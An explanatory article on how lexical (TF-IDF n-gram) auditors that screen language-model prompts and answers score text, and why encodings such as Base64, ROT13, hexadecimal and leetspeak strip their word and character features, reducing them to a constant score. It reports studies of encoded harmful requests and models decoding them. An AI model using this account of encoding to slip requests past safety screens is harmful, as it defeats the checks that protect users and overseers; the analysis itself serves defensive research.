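# Why word and character n-gram classifiers fail on encoded harmful text

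## How lexical auditors score text

A lexical auditor is a classifier that judges a text by its words and short character sequences. It multiplies the count of each by a weight, adds up the products and flags the text if the sum passes a threshold. It does not represent what the text means. Researchers at Yahoo and the Wikimedia Foundation built such classifiers in the 2010s to find abusive comments, and developers now put them around large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, to catch harmful requests and answers. They often do well on ordinary prose. They can fail when someone encodes the prose in a format such as Base64, because the encoding replaces the familiar words and sequences with a string of letters, digits and symbols that anyone can decode.

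### Where they run, and why people keep them

In most recent work, the auditor screens prompts before they reach the model. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents several auditors built to catch jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) targets prompt injections, which try to override a model's existing instructions. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that also tests injection detectors on obfuscated prompts, includes an auditor built on single words and word pairs.

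An auditor can also screen a model's answers, as in the experiments of Luo and Gowda (2026) in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*. Researchers also run auditors on datasets before using them. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) starts with 161,430 adversarial prompts labeled harmful and repeatedly keeps the half that a lexical classifier is worst at separating from harmless prompts. The goal is a test set in which wording alone does not reveal the label.

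Lexical auditors are attractive mostly because they are fast and cheap to run. Majhi and colleagues' linear classifiers took 3.4 to 5.3 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, and the fastest cost an estimated 17 cents per million requests. A fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, took 48.5 milliseconds on a graphics card and cost $13.54 per million requests. On prompts from the same sources as the training data, the linear classifiers had an F1 of 0.959 to 0.964, close to Gemma's 0.974. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and balances the share of harmful texts caught against the share of flags that are right.

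Corll also argues on security grounds that the first screen, which runs on every request, should be fast, deterministic and open to inspection, and should not follow instructions. A weighted sum meets the last requirement, unlike a language model, which can be swayed by the text it is checking. Anyone can also print the weights and see which features pushed a given text over the threshold. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, similarly keep a lexical classifier in their comparison because it gives a transparent lower bound on how much of the signal lies in wording alone.

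### From a sentence to a score

An auditor that flags texts about baking might receive the sentence "Bake the bread, then slice the bread." (The numbers in this example are invented.) The auditor first converts the text to lower case, so that "Bake" and "bake" count as the same word, then splits it at spaces and punctuation into seven words.

It then extracts n-grams. A word n-gram is n consecutive words used as one feature. Auditors commonly use single words and pairs, written 1–2-grams, so the sentence yields "bake", "the", "bread", "bake the" and "the bread". A character n-gram is n consecutive characters. With lengths from 3 to 5, the word "bread" yields "bre", "rea", "ead", "brea", "read" and "bread", plus six more that include the space before or after the word.

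The program counts only the features in its vocabulary, a list fixed during training. The combined word-and-character version of Majhi and colleagues has about 20,000 features, and Corll caps the production version at 15,000. The baking auditor has five, which don't include "slice" or "then", so the program ignores both words.

Raw counts would give too much room to words like "the". TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, therefore multiplies each count by a factor that shrinks as the feature becomes more common:

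idf = log(N / n)

Here N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the feature. With 1,000 training texts and base-10 logarithms, "bread", which occurs in 10 of them, gets a factor of 2, while "the", which occurs in all of them, gets 0. Many implementations add constants so that no factor falls to zero, and many also take the logarithm of the count, so that the tenth "bread" in a text adds less than the first.

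Next comes length normalisation. The program divides every value by the square root of the sum of their squares, which for this sentence is √(4² + 1² + 2² + 2² + 0²) = 5. Without this step a long text would get a more extreme score than a short one merely for having more words in it. The result is a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, one per feature, and the score is

s(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and b is a constant, the intercept.

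| Feature | Count | Training texts with it | Count × idf | Normalised (xᵢ) | Weight (wᵢ) | wᵢxᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bread" (word) | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| "bake" (word) | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| "bake the" (word pair) | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| "read" (characters) | 2 | 100 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| "the" (word) | 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column sums to 2.6. Adding the intercept of −1.5 gives a score of 1.1, so the auditor flags the sentence if the threshold is 0. The sequence "read" has a negative weight because it appeared more often in "ready" and "thread" than in "bread" in this imaginary training set.

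In a real auditor, the weights come from labelled examples. Logistic regression, the most common method, picks the weights and intercept that make the labels in the training data as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. It also turns a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.75 here. A linear support vector machine (SVM), the other usual choice, computes the same kind of weighted sum but is trained to find the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes.

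If a text contains no feature from the vocabulary, every xᵢ is zero and the score is just the intercept, b. A bread recipe in Finnish or Base64 would almost certainly score −1.5 or close to it on the baking auditor, and would pass. It would pass by default, because the intercept is below the threshold, even though the auditor has found no evidence either way. An auditor with an intercept above the threshold would flag the same recipe.

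### Measuring how well the score works

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the auditor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Because harmless prompts dominate real traffic, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose an auditor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% receives 10,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones. It flags 90 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. For this reason, Akinrele and Gowda insist on testing detectors at low false-positive rates, since a detector that interrupts too many harmless prompts is unusable even if its average figures are good.

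AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. If two harmful texts score 1.1 and 0.3 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and −1.5, three of the four harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Adding the same constant to every score leaves AUROC unchanged. An auditor can therefore have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful texts, if harmful and harmless scores have all fallen by the same amount and most of the harmful ones are now below the threshold.

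### Why character n-grams came in

Filters in the mid-2010s were usually simpler. Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues observed in *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content* that most commercial products relied on blacklists and regular expressions (patterns for matching strings), and they proposed a trained classifier instead. A classifier that uses only word counts still shares one weakness with a blacklist, because it treats an unexpected form of a word as a different word. If its training text contained "bread" but not "breads", it can't connect the plural to the singular.

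Character n-grams reduce this problem. Of the twelve 3–5-grams in "bread", nine also appear in "breads". Nine also appear when the writer omits the spaces and types "bakethebread", which matches no word features. A typing error in the middle of a word leaves fewer matches, but "bresd" still shares three n-grams with "bread", while a word feature would not match.

Several studies of abusive language found that character features mattered in practice. Mehdad and Tetreault (2016), in *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?*, made the first systematic comparison and reported that character-based features beat earlier methods on user comments. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, used character n-grams on a corpus of more than 16,000 tweets, along with information about each tweet's author and context.

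In *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had crowd workers judge whether each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages contained a personal attack, with at least ten workers per comment. They then trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on either word or character n-grams. Character n-grams outperformed word n-grams in every matched comparison. With logistic regression and majority-vote labels, AUROC was 0.946 for word n-grams and 0.962 for character n-grams. They suspected that character n-grams did better because they are more robust to spelling variation, since people often misspell the expletives common in personal attacks. They used the best of these classifiers to score all 63 million comments in the archive.

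Accuracy does not keep rising as character sequences get longer or feature sets get bigger. In *Detecting Hate Speech in Social Media* (2017), which sorted posts into three classes, accuracy was 73.6% with character pairs, peaked at 78.0% with 4-grams and fell to 75.8% with 8-grams. Combining all 5.5 million features gave 77.5%. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) showed that character n-grams could also improve the neural networks of the time. It criticized earlier n-gram work for not explicitly addressing deliberate obfuscation, so the evidence for character n-grams was about ordinary untidy spelling.

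### What the auditor learns from plain text

How well this scoring works depends on whether harmful and harmless texts use different words, which they often do. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained a TF-IDF logistic regression on single words and word pairs. It reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection, which they attributed to distinctive vocabulary such as slurs and stock injection phrases. The toxicity AUROC fell from 0.904 with about 5,000 labeled training examples to 0.836 with 500.

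XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, removes most of that advantage because the same alarming words occur in both groups. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process has an unsafe counterpart that also uses "kill". In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained four text-only classifiers on XSTest, each time holding out one type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart.

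| Input to the classifier | AUROC on XSTest | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.679 | ± 0.087 |
| Single words and pairs | 0.680 | ± 0.129 |
| Character 3–5-grams | 0.728 | ± 0.080 |
| Prompt length only | 0.508 | ± 0.194 |

The character classifier scored highest, as in the older studies, but the intervals overlap heavily. Tsatsos also warns that the intervals are too narrow, because any two of the eight training sets share most of their prompts, so the ranking is suggestive at most. The drop from the 0.90s to about 0.7 is much harder to dismiss, even allowing for the small training set. On OR-Bench, another collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the XSTest-trained character classifier scored 0.640.

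The weights can also be inspected to see which features produced a score. Corll found that the weaker versions of the injection detector had put their weight on fragments of "secret", "password" and "confidential". These fragments pick out prompts that mention sensitive things, whether or not they are attacks. When Corll matched each group of attacks with harmless texts similar in language, topic, format and length, the weights shifted towards phrases meant to override instructions.

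Luo and Gowda sampled answers from several small language models to requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful and benign behaviours, and trained a TF-IDF logistic regression to tell successful jailbreaks from other answers. The features that counted most towards "jailbreak" included "start by", "here are", "the following" and "you should". None of the top 50 was a term for any kind of harm, and 32% were markers of step-by-step procedure. The features that counted against "jailbreak" included words typical of refusals ("unfortunately") and essays ("therefore", "references"), along with "url_0", apparently a leftover from preprocessing.

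The errors followed from the weights. The detector flagged one refusal as a jailbreak after it offered help with the words "here are some resources", and it gave low scores to harmful answers written as stories or descriptions. Only 3 of the 16 successful jailbreaks from one model, distilgpt2, contained any such procedural marker. Luo and Gowda conclude that the detector behaves more like a classifier of style than of safety. The labels may partly explain this. Simple rules assigned them, and one rule checked for harmful or instruction-like content, so a detector that reproduced the labels faithfully would also favor instructions.

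Weights of this kind transfer poorly, even between plain-text sources. When Majhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on four collections of jailbreaks and tested them on five others, recall fell from about 95% to between 23% and 27%. The versions with character n-grams did slightly worse than the one that used only words. A gradient-boosted tree model using the same kind of features scored 72% of the unfamiliar attacks as harmless with high confidence, so a system that passed only uncertain cases to a stronger model would not have escalated those attacks.

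## What counts as encoding-style obfuscation

Encoding-style obfuscation means rewriting a text by a reversible rule that acts on its characters or on the bytes that store them, so that the person or model meant to read it can recover the message. ROT13, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so the plaintext (the text before encoding) "bake bread" becomes "onxr oernq". Applying ROT13 again restores the original. Encoding keeps the wording of a message but changes the characters that spell it, whereas the unfamiliar jailbreaks that Majhi and colleagues' classifiers missed used ordinary words.

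Some familiar rules are only roughly reversible. Leetspeak replaces letters with digits that resemble them, such as 3 for e and 4 for a. "Bake at 350" becomes "b4k3 47 350", and a program that swapped every digit back would produce "bake at eso". A human reader can recognize 350 as an oven temperature and leave it alone. Pig Latin moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", so "slack" and "lacks" both become "ackslay", and the reader needs context to tell them apart. Both rules still count as encoding-style obfuscation because the recipient nearly always recovers the right message.

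### What the definition leaves out

Paraphrase, translation, slang and euphemism change the words or what they mean. "Put the dough in the oven" means roughly the same as "bake the bread", but no character-level rule converts one into the other. Slang can leave every character unchanged, as when "bread" means money.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of coded language on social media. Its class of "formal encoding systems" covers defined, reversible transformations in which the encoded form need not resemble the intended one. Euphemism, reassigned words and translation fall outside this class, as does leetspeak, because people can usually read it without working through a rule. *Broken-Token* (2025), a paper on filtering obfuscated prompts, groups leetspeak with Base64 and the Caesar cipher (the family of alphabet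 shifts that includes ROT13). The broader grouping suits the study of lexical auditors, because both leetspeak and formal encodings remove the features they recognize.

Lexical classifiers also have trouble with coded words. Firoozfar and colleagues trained two of them to decide whether a TikTok or Bluesky post contained any coded expression, and split the data so that no source keyword appeared in both the training and test sets. A TF-IDF logistic regression reached 68.1% accuracy and a support vector machine on character n-grams 68.4%, while the best language model they prompted reached 84.3%. Applying the inverse rule to a Base64 string recovers the original words, but no decoder can turn "bread" back into "money", so a classifier needs examples of the new usage or a way to use context.

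Encryption with a secret key is also reversible, but only for someone who has the key. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the internet standard for these formats, warns that they hide a password from casual view but provide no computational confidentiality. Users have leaked passwords by posting encoded logs they thought were protected.

The same letter substitution can be an encoding for a recipient who has the table and work as encryption against one who lacks it. ROT13 is one of about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to substitute the 26 letters, and it counts as an encoding because its table is public. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test of the second case, in which language models received text scrambled with an unknown table, in a language they also had to guess. Their attempts scored below 5 on BLEU, a 0–100 measure of overlap with the correct text, even when they guessed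 the language correctly. The task was harder than a newspaper cryptogram, whose solver knows the language, so the result doesn't show that models can't break such ciphers in English.

Text can also be hidden without being encoded, for example as white letters on a white page. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections, classifies such tricks as delivery if they leave the model's input unchanged. An auditor that reads the page's raw text would still see all the hidden words.

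### What each rule does to the characters

The common rules replace some characters, insert extra ones, replace every letter from a fixed table, change the order, or regroup the underlying bits.

| Rule | "bake bread" becomes | Word boundaries survive? | Character order survives? | Alphabet survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak (replaces some) | b4k3 br34d | Yes | Yes | Partly: digits mix with letters |
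| Look-alike letters (replaces some) | Same on screen, but "a" and "e" are Cyrillic | Yes | Yes | Partly: two scripts mix |
| Added spaces (inserts) | b a k e b r e a d | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-width characters (inserts) | Same on screen, with invisible characters between letters | Depends on how the program splits words | Yes | Partly: invisible characters mix with letters |
| ROT13 (fixed table) | onxr oernq | Yes | Yes, though every letter changes | Yes |
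| Reversal (reorders) | daerb ekab | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hexadecimal (regroups bits) | 62616b65206272656164 | No | Yes, at two symbols per character | No: 0–9 and a–f |
| Binary (writes out bits) | 01100010 01100001 … | No | Yes, at eight digits per character | No: 0 and 1 |
| Base64 (regroups bits) | YmFrZSBicmVhZA== | No | Roughly: one symbol can mix two characters | No: 64 symbols, plus "=" as filler |

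Leetspeak and look-alike letters are partial perturbations, which change some characters but leave many others as they were. Short words may not change at all. The effect also depends on whether the method rearranges words or characters. Reversing the word order of "bake bread" gives "bread bake", which leaves each word intact, while reversing the characters in a text leaves almost no words intact.

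Hexadecimal and Base64 both start from the bytes in which a computer stores text. The letters "bak" are three bytes of eight bits each:

01100010 01100001 01101011

Hexadecimal cuts every byte in half and writes one symbol per half, so "b" always becomes 62. Base64 cuts the same 24 bits into four groups of six:

011000 100110 000101 101011

These are the numbers 24, 38, 5 and 43, which stand for Y, m, F and r in Josefsson's table. The "m" takes two of its bits from "b" and four from "a", so it doesn't correspond to either letter.

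### Hard cases

"How long should I bake the oernq?" has one encoded word and six plain ones. The definition applies only to "oernq", and the baking auditor from the earlier example would still count "bake" and "bake the". Firoozfar and colleagues had annotators mark the shortest span that carried a coded meaning. Studies of auditors similarly need to record which part of a text is encoded, since "encoded text" could otherwise mean one word in seven or the whole message.

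Often the whole message is encoded but sits inside a wrapper, plain text that tells the recipient what to do with the message. An auditor can score the wrapper normally, so it may flag the prompt because of the word "decode" and not because of anything in the message. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a prompt differs from the plaintext in both its characters and its wrapper, and therefore also tests plaintext inside each wrapper.

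Two encodings applied in turn still meet the definition, because the recipient can undo them in reverse order. ROT13 followed by Base64 turns "bake bread" into "b254ciBvZXJucQ==". Undoing the Base64 gives "onxr oernq", which the recipient then decodes with ROT13. A second encoding doesn't always add anything, though. Applying ROT13 twice returns the original text, and alphabet shifts of 3 and 5 amount to a single shift of 8.

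An email attachment may use the same Base64 encoding as an obfuscated prompt. The encoding lets the attachment pass through older mail systems built for plain text, and the sender isn't hiding anything. The characters don't show the sender's purpose, so a reader can use the definition to identify an encoding but not an intent to obfuscate. A git commit hash, which identifies a saved change to a program in version-control software, looks like hexadecimal-encoded text. It can't be decoded into that change, so it contains no recoverable message.

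Treating every such string as suspect can block harmless text. For *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent a harmless ROT13 sentence to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the safety filters paused the chat. Anthropic warned users on its help page that Base64 strings, commit hashes and hexadecimal sequences could trigger the filters.

### Whether the recipient can decode

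An encoded request can do harm only if someone or something decodes it. A person with a free web tool or a model that can run code can undo every rule in the table. A model without tools may fail, and several 2026 studies found that small models often do.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026). Maddula rewrote 300 harmful requests in six ways each, which gave 2,100 prompts including the originals. Five open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run), with 3 to 9 billion parameters, answered every prompt once. Automatic rules and a larger language model then sorted the 10,500 answers into four outcomes: harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure and indeterminate. Separating out comprehension failures matters because, in a simple count of harmful answers, a model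 that only misread the request would appear safe.

Encoding the plain requests in Base64 reduced harmful answers from 22.87% to 0.13% of responses and raised comprehension failures from 0.27% to 65.60%. Maddula also found that, of the 343 cases in which a model had answered the plain request harmfully, 299 became comprehension failures in Base64 and only 34 became safe responses.

Models often responded that they had decoded the Base64 but then answered something else. Mistral 7B, for example, gave a recipe for tomato sauce. It also misinterpreted "573p-by-573p", leetspeak for "step-by-step", as a request for an image of 573 by 573 pixels.

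| Comprehension failures (%) | Plain text | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters | Leetspeak | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 16.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 96.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 37.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.3 | 1.7 | 10.3 | 42.0 | 91.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 18.3 | 84.3 | 96.7 |

One of the other two rewritings surrounded an unchanged request with emojis and caused almost no failures (0.13%). The other combined leetspeak with look-alike letters and emojis, and had a failure rate of 34.47%. The low figures for invisible characters are weak evidence about obfuscation, because Maddula placed the characters in blocks before and after the request and left its words unbroken. The leetspeak, look-alike and Base64 prompts also contained emojis, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each change.

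The Base64 column is hard to interpret because a short refusal counts as a safe response whether or not the model understood the request. The 27.0% for Llama 3.1 8B therefore doesn't mean that it understood the other prompts. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, dropped the instruction-tuned version of that model from their Base64 test because it could not decode the strings. Llama may have refused many of Maddula's prompts just because they were in Base64.

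Other errors overstate how often the models failed to understand prompts. A human annotator checked 29 comprehension-failure labels on the leetspeak, Base64 and combined prompts and confirmed only 19. Maddula also ran compressed versions of the models, which may have reduced their comprehension, and included no harmless requests for comparison. A sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, misread only 4% of the leetspeak prompts. It returned nothing for the 300 Base64 prompts, but Maddula traced the empty answers to the generation settings, so they don't show whether the model can decode Base64.

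Other tests also found that small models often cannot decode encoded text. Orgad and colleagues found that none of their three main models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) could decode ROT13. Zhang and colleagues measured how often two models could restate a text encoded in 19 ways. Llama-3.1-8B failed every time on 12 of the encodings, and Mistral-7B on 14.

These limits do not apply to larger or newer models. *Base64Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, tested models on encoding and decoding 1,700 strings without tools or written-out reasoning. Many of the strings were random keys and identifiers, which are harder to reconstruct than prose. Models with 8 billion parameters failed on almost everything beyond common words, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the tasks exactly right and 91.6% at least nearly right.

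In 2026 even the cheaper commercial models decoded Base64 almost perfectly. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash encoded messages and the encoding rule. Each model recovered at least 86 of 87 Base64 messages and 53 of 56 hexadecimal ones. Sweigart sent models a ROT13 sentence asking them to call him Christopher, with no hint about the cipher. GPT-5.2 Instant, a DeepSeek model and Gemini 3 Pro all complied. He tried only one short sentence, once per model, but this is enough to show that failure on ROT13 is not a general limit of language models.

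A small model's inability to read an encoding is weak protection. If a developer puts a stronger model behind the same auditor, that model may be able to read encoded requests that the small one couldn't.

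## Why encoding removes both word and character n-gram evidence

A lexical auditor scores text using only the n-grams that received a weight in training. Encoding replaces those n-grams with others, so harmful and harmless messages get the same score, or scores that differ for reasons unrelated to harm. Character n-grams help when a writer changes a few letters, because the unchanged stretches between them still match, but ROT13 and Base64 leave no such stretches inside words.

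### From missing features to a constant score

As the baking example showed, a text with no known features scores only b, the intercept. *Feature extraction*, from the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library many researchers use to build such classifiers, gives an example. After training on four short sentences, the program converts "Something completely new." into a row of nine zeros, because none of its words occurred in those sentences. An empty text would produce the same row, so the row doesn't record that the text contained three unknown words.

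Encoding has the same effect on the baking auditor. In Base64, "bake the bread" becomes "YmFrZSB0aGUgYnJlYWQ=" and "sweep the floor" becomes "c3dlZXAgdGhlIGZsb29y". Neither string contains any of the auditor's five features, so both score −1.5. Any two texts whose encoded forms contain no known feature get this same score, however different their messages are. This assumes that the training data did not include text in the same encoding.

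When every text scores b, all harmful–harmless pairs tie. AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ranking, so it is 0.5. A threshold above b lets everything through, and one below b flags everything. If 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless texts are encoded, the lower threshold catches all the harmful ones, but 99% of its flags are wrong. Changing the threshold can't separate texts with equal scores, though it would help if encoding instead lowered all scores by the same amount.

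The same argument applies to random forests and gradient-boosted trees, two common classifiers that don't use a weighted sum of feature values. They pass a text through yes-or-no tests on its feature values, so two texts with identical values take the same path through every tree and get the same output, although that output is no longer the intercept.

A classifier can also appear skilled when it is only giving its default verdict. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested hate-speech classifiers on tweets that were offensive but not hateful. One neural network correctly classified 89% of them as non-hateful, compared with 23% to 40% for four other classifiers. That network had a small vocabulary, so it replaced more than 40% of the words in an average tweet with a placeholder for unknown words, which it had learned to associate with harmless text. A network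 like this would also tend to classify encoded hate speech as harmless.

### The trigrams in "password"

The constant-score argument requires that no known feature survives, but character n-grams were introduced because some usually do. "Password", which contains six trigrams (character 3-grams), is a realistic test word because Corll's weaker injection detectors put weight on fragments of it.

| Written form | Trigrams | Shared with "password" |
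|---|---|---|
| password | pas, ass, ssw, swo, wor, ord | 6 |
| passw0rd (one digit) | pas, ass, ssw, sw0, w0r, 0rd | 3 |
| p455w0rd (leetspeak) | p45, 455, 55w, 5w0, w0r, 0rd | 0 |
| cnffjbeq (ROT13) | cnf, nff, ffj, fjb, jbe, beq | 0 |
| cGFzc3dvcmQ= (Base64) | cGF, GFz, Fzc, zc3, c3d, 3dv, dvc, vcm, cmQ, mQ= | 0 |

A word feature matches only the first row. The auditor treats "Passw0rd" as a different word, as it did "bresd", but half of its trigrams are unchanged. Character n-grams handle this case well because the auditor still has some evidence if "pas", "ass" and "ssw" have positive weights.

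The leetspeak version uses the letter map in *Broken-Token*, which replaces a with 4, s with 5 and o with 0. This changes only four of the eight letters, but the remaining letters (p, w, r and d) never appear three in a row, so every trigram includes at least one digit.

If two spellings share no trigrams, adding longer n-grams can't recover a match, because every 4-gram or 5-gram contains trigrams. Shorter n-grams can still match. "Password" and "p455w0rd" share the pair "rd" and a few single letters, but these occur in so many unrelated words that they are weak evidence of the topic. Auditors that include the space around a word also match "rd" followed by a space, but "bird" and "cupboard" have the same ending.

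### How quickly n-grams disappear

The number of survivors follows a simple rule if each character changes independently with the same probability p. An n-gram survives only if all n of its characters stay the same, so

P(survives) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Geneticists use the same formula to compare DNA sequences. In *A k-mer-Based Estimator of the Substitution Rate Between Repetitive Sequences* (Wu, Blanca and Medvedev, 2025), a k-mer is a run of k consecutive DNA letters, and the formula gives the chance that random mutation leaves it unchanged. If a sequence has L different k-mers and mutation never creates a match by accident, the expected number left unchanged is L(1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that any one letter changes. For the six trigrams in "password" and p = 0.3, that is 6 × 0.343, or about two.

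| Chance that each character changes | Trigrams that survive | 5-grams that survive | Eight-letter words that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 6% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table shows that character n-grams help only when some characters stay unchanged. With 10% of characters changed, most trigrams survive but fewer than half of the eight-letter words do. At 30%, a trigram is about six times as likely to survive as an eight-letter word. When every character changes, neither survives. ROT13 corresponds to this last row, except that it leaves digits, spaces and punctuation unchanged. Base64 isn't a letter-for-letter substitution, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it, but the result for "password" was the same.

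*A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), a paper about Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, used this random process to test classifiers. It replaced letters in a set of English comments with readable substitutes at rates from 0 to 50%, in steps of 10 points. At the highest rate, an auditor built on character trigrams would find only about one in eight of the original trigrams.

Real rewriting is less random than the formula assumes. Leetspeak with a fixed map changes the same letters every time, so it can change every letter in some words and none in others. *Broken-Token*'s map turns "crunchy toast" into "crunchy 70457", changing 5 of the 12 letters, or 42%. If those changes fell at random, "crunchy" would have about a 2% chance of surviving, but it survives because none of its letters is on the map. The evidence an auditor loses to leetspeak therefore depends on the spelling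 of its most heavily weighted words.

### Matches by chance

Encoded text still contains some familiar trigrams. The Base64 form of "bake bread" is "YmFrZSBicmVhZA==", which contains "Bic". In lower case, that is a trigram of "bicycle" and "cubic". Reversing "password" gives "drowssap", which contains "row" and "sap". All but very short encoded texts will usually match a few features, so their scores will not all equal the intercept exactly.

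These matches exist, but their weights come from unrelated plaintext. Suppose the baking auditor has a sixth feature, "bic", with a weight of 1.8 because recipes often mention bicarbonate of soda. The Base64 form of "bake bread" would match that feature and nothing else. Its score would be −1.5 + 1.8 = 0.3, so the auditor would flag it, apparently correctly. But "take brooms" becomes "dGFrZSBicm9vbXM=", which also contains "Bic" and gets the same score. "Bake the bread" doesn't produce "Bic" and passes at −1.5.

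Length normalisation makes a lone match count for more. If only one value in the vector is above zero, dividing it by the vector's length gives 1, however small it was. In scikit-learn's worked example, texts that contain only one word, repeated two, three or four times, all get a value of 1.0 for that word. In an unencoded recipe that matched ten features equally, "bic" would have a value of 1/√10, or about 0.32, and would add 0.57 to the score, whereas in the encoded text it adds its full weight of 1.8.

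Longer texts don't average the noise away. Suppose an encoded text matches m features by chance, all with equal values, and their weights behave like random draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After normalisation, each value is 1/√m, and the sum of the weighted values has

mean = μ√m and standard deviation = σ

The spread stays the same regardless of the number of matches, m. If the average weight isn't zero, the score also tends to rise or fall as m grows, and m grows with the length of the text. The score can therefore reflect the text's length even when it contains no information about what the message says.

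This matters for evaluation because harmful and harmless test prompts often differ in length. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with a different kind of classifier, linear probes that read the internal activity of two neural content filters. They trained the probes on plain prompts and tested whether the probes could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones after encoding. With an ordinary significance test, the probes appeared to succeed on 17 of 19 encodings for one filter and 12 of 19 for the other. After controlling for length, only 6 and 7 remained. An AUROC slightly above 0.5 on encoded text is therefore weak evidence that a lexical auditor has found harmful content, unless the test also controls for length.

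Some chance matches are systematic. ROT13 turns every "ing" into "vat", a trigram of "private", and every "the" into "gur", a trigram of "figure". An auditor with a weight for "vat" would apply it to ROT13 text in proportion to the number of "-ing" words. If the harmful texts in a test set happened to contain more of these words, the scores would separate them slightly from the harmless texts. Whether the harmful texts scored higher or lower would depend on the weight the auditor had learned for "vat" from words like "private".

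Short n-grams cause most of these coincidences. *YACHT*, a statistical test for detecting microbes from DNA fragments, uses the same survival model and assumes that a mutated k-mer never turns into another one on the list. It warns that the assumption fails when k is too small. Wu and colleagues derive the probability of such an accident. Adapted from the four letters of DNA to the 26 of the alphabet, the chance that an n-gram turns into a particular other one that differs from it in d places is

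(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ × (p/25)ᵈ

If each letter is replaced at random with probability p = 0.3, "bun" becomes "bin" about 0.6% of the time. Under partial perturbation, accidental matches with any one feature are therefore rare compared with the third of trigrams that survive. No trigrams survive full encoding, so any remaining matches are accidental.

### Lowercasing Base64

Most lexical auditors convert text to lower case first. This loses little information in plain English, but in Base64 "Y" and "y" are different symbols with different values. Lowercasing reduces the 64 symbols to 38 (26 letters, 10 digits, "+" and "/"). "cGFzc3dvcmQ=" has ten letters, so it is one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings that become "cgfzc3dvcmq=". A program that receives only the lowercase version can't decode it directly, because the original capitalization is missing.

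Lowercasing Base64 text also produces more chance matches. If all 64 symbols were equally likely, which is only roughly true, a given lowercase letter would have a 1/64 probability of appearing at any position before lowercasing and 1/32 after it. A given three-letter sequence would become 2³ = 8 times as likely, and a five-letter sequence 32 times as likely.

Suppose an auditor's vocabulary includes 3,000 three-letter sequences, and a 150-character message is encoded as 200 Base64 symbols. About 2 of the encoded string's 198 trigrams would match the vocabulary by chance, or about 18 if the string were lowercased. Longer sequences would rarely match even after lowercasing. If the vocabulary had 5,000 five-letter sequences, only about 3 in 100 such strings would contain one.

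In the hexadecimal form of ordinary English text, the first symbol of every pair is a digit, so two letters never appear side by side and the encoded text can't match any trigram made only of letters. Any chance matches would have to come from features that contain digits, such as fragments of years, prices or phone numbers.

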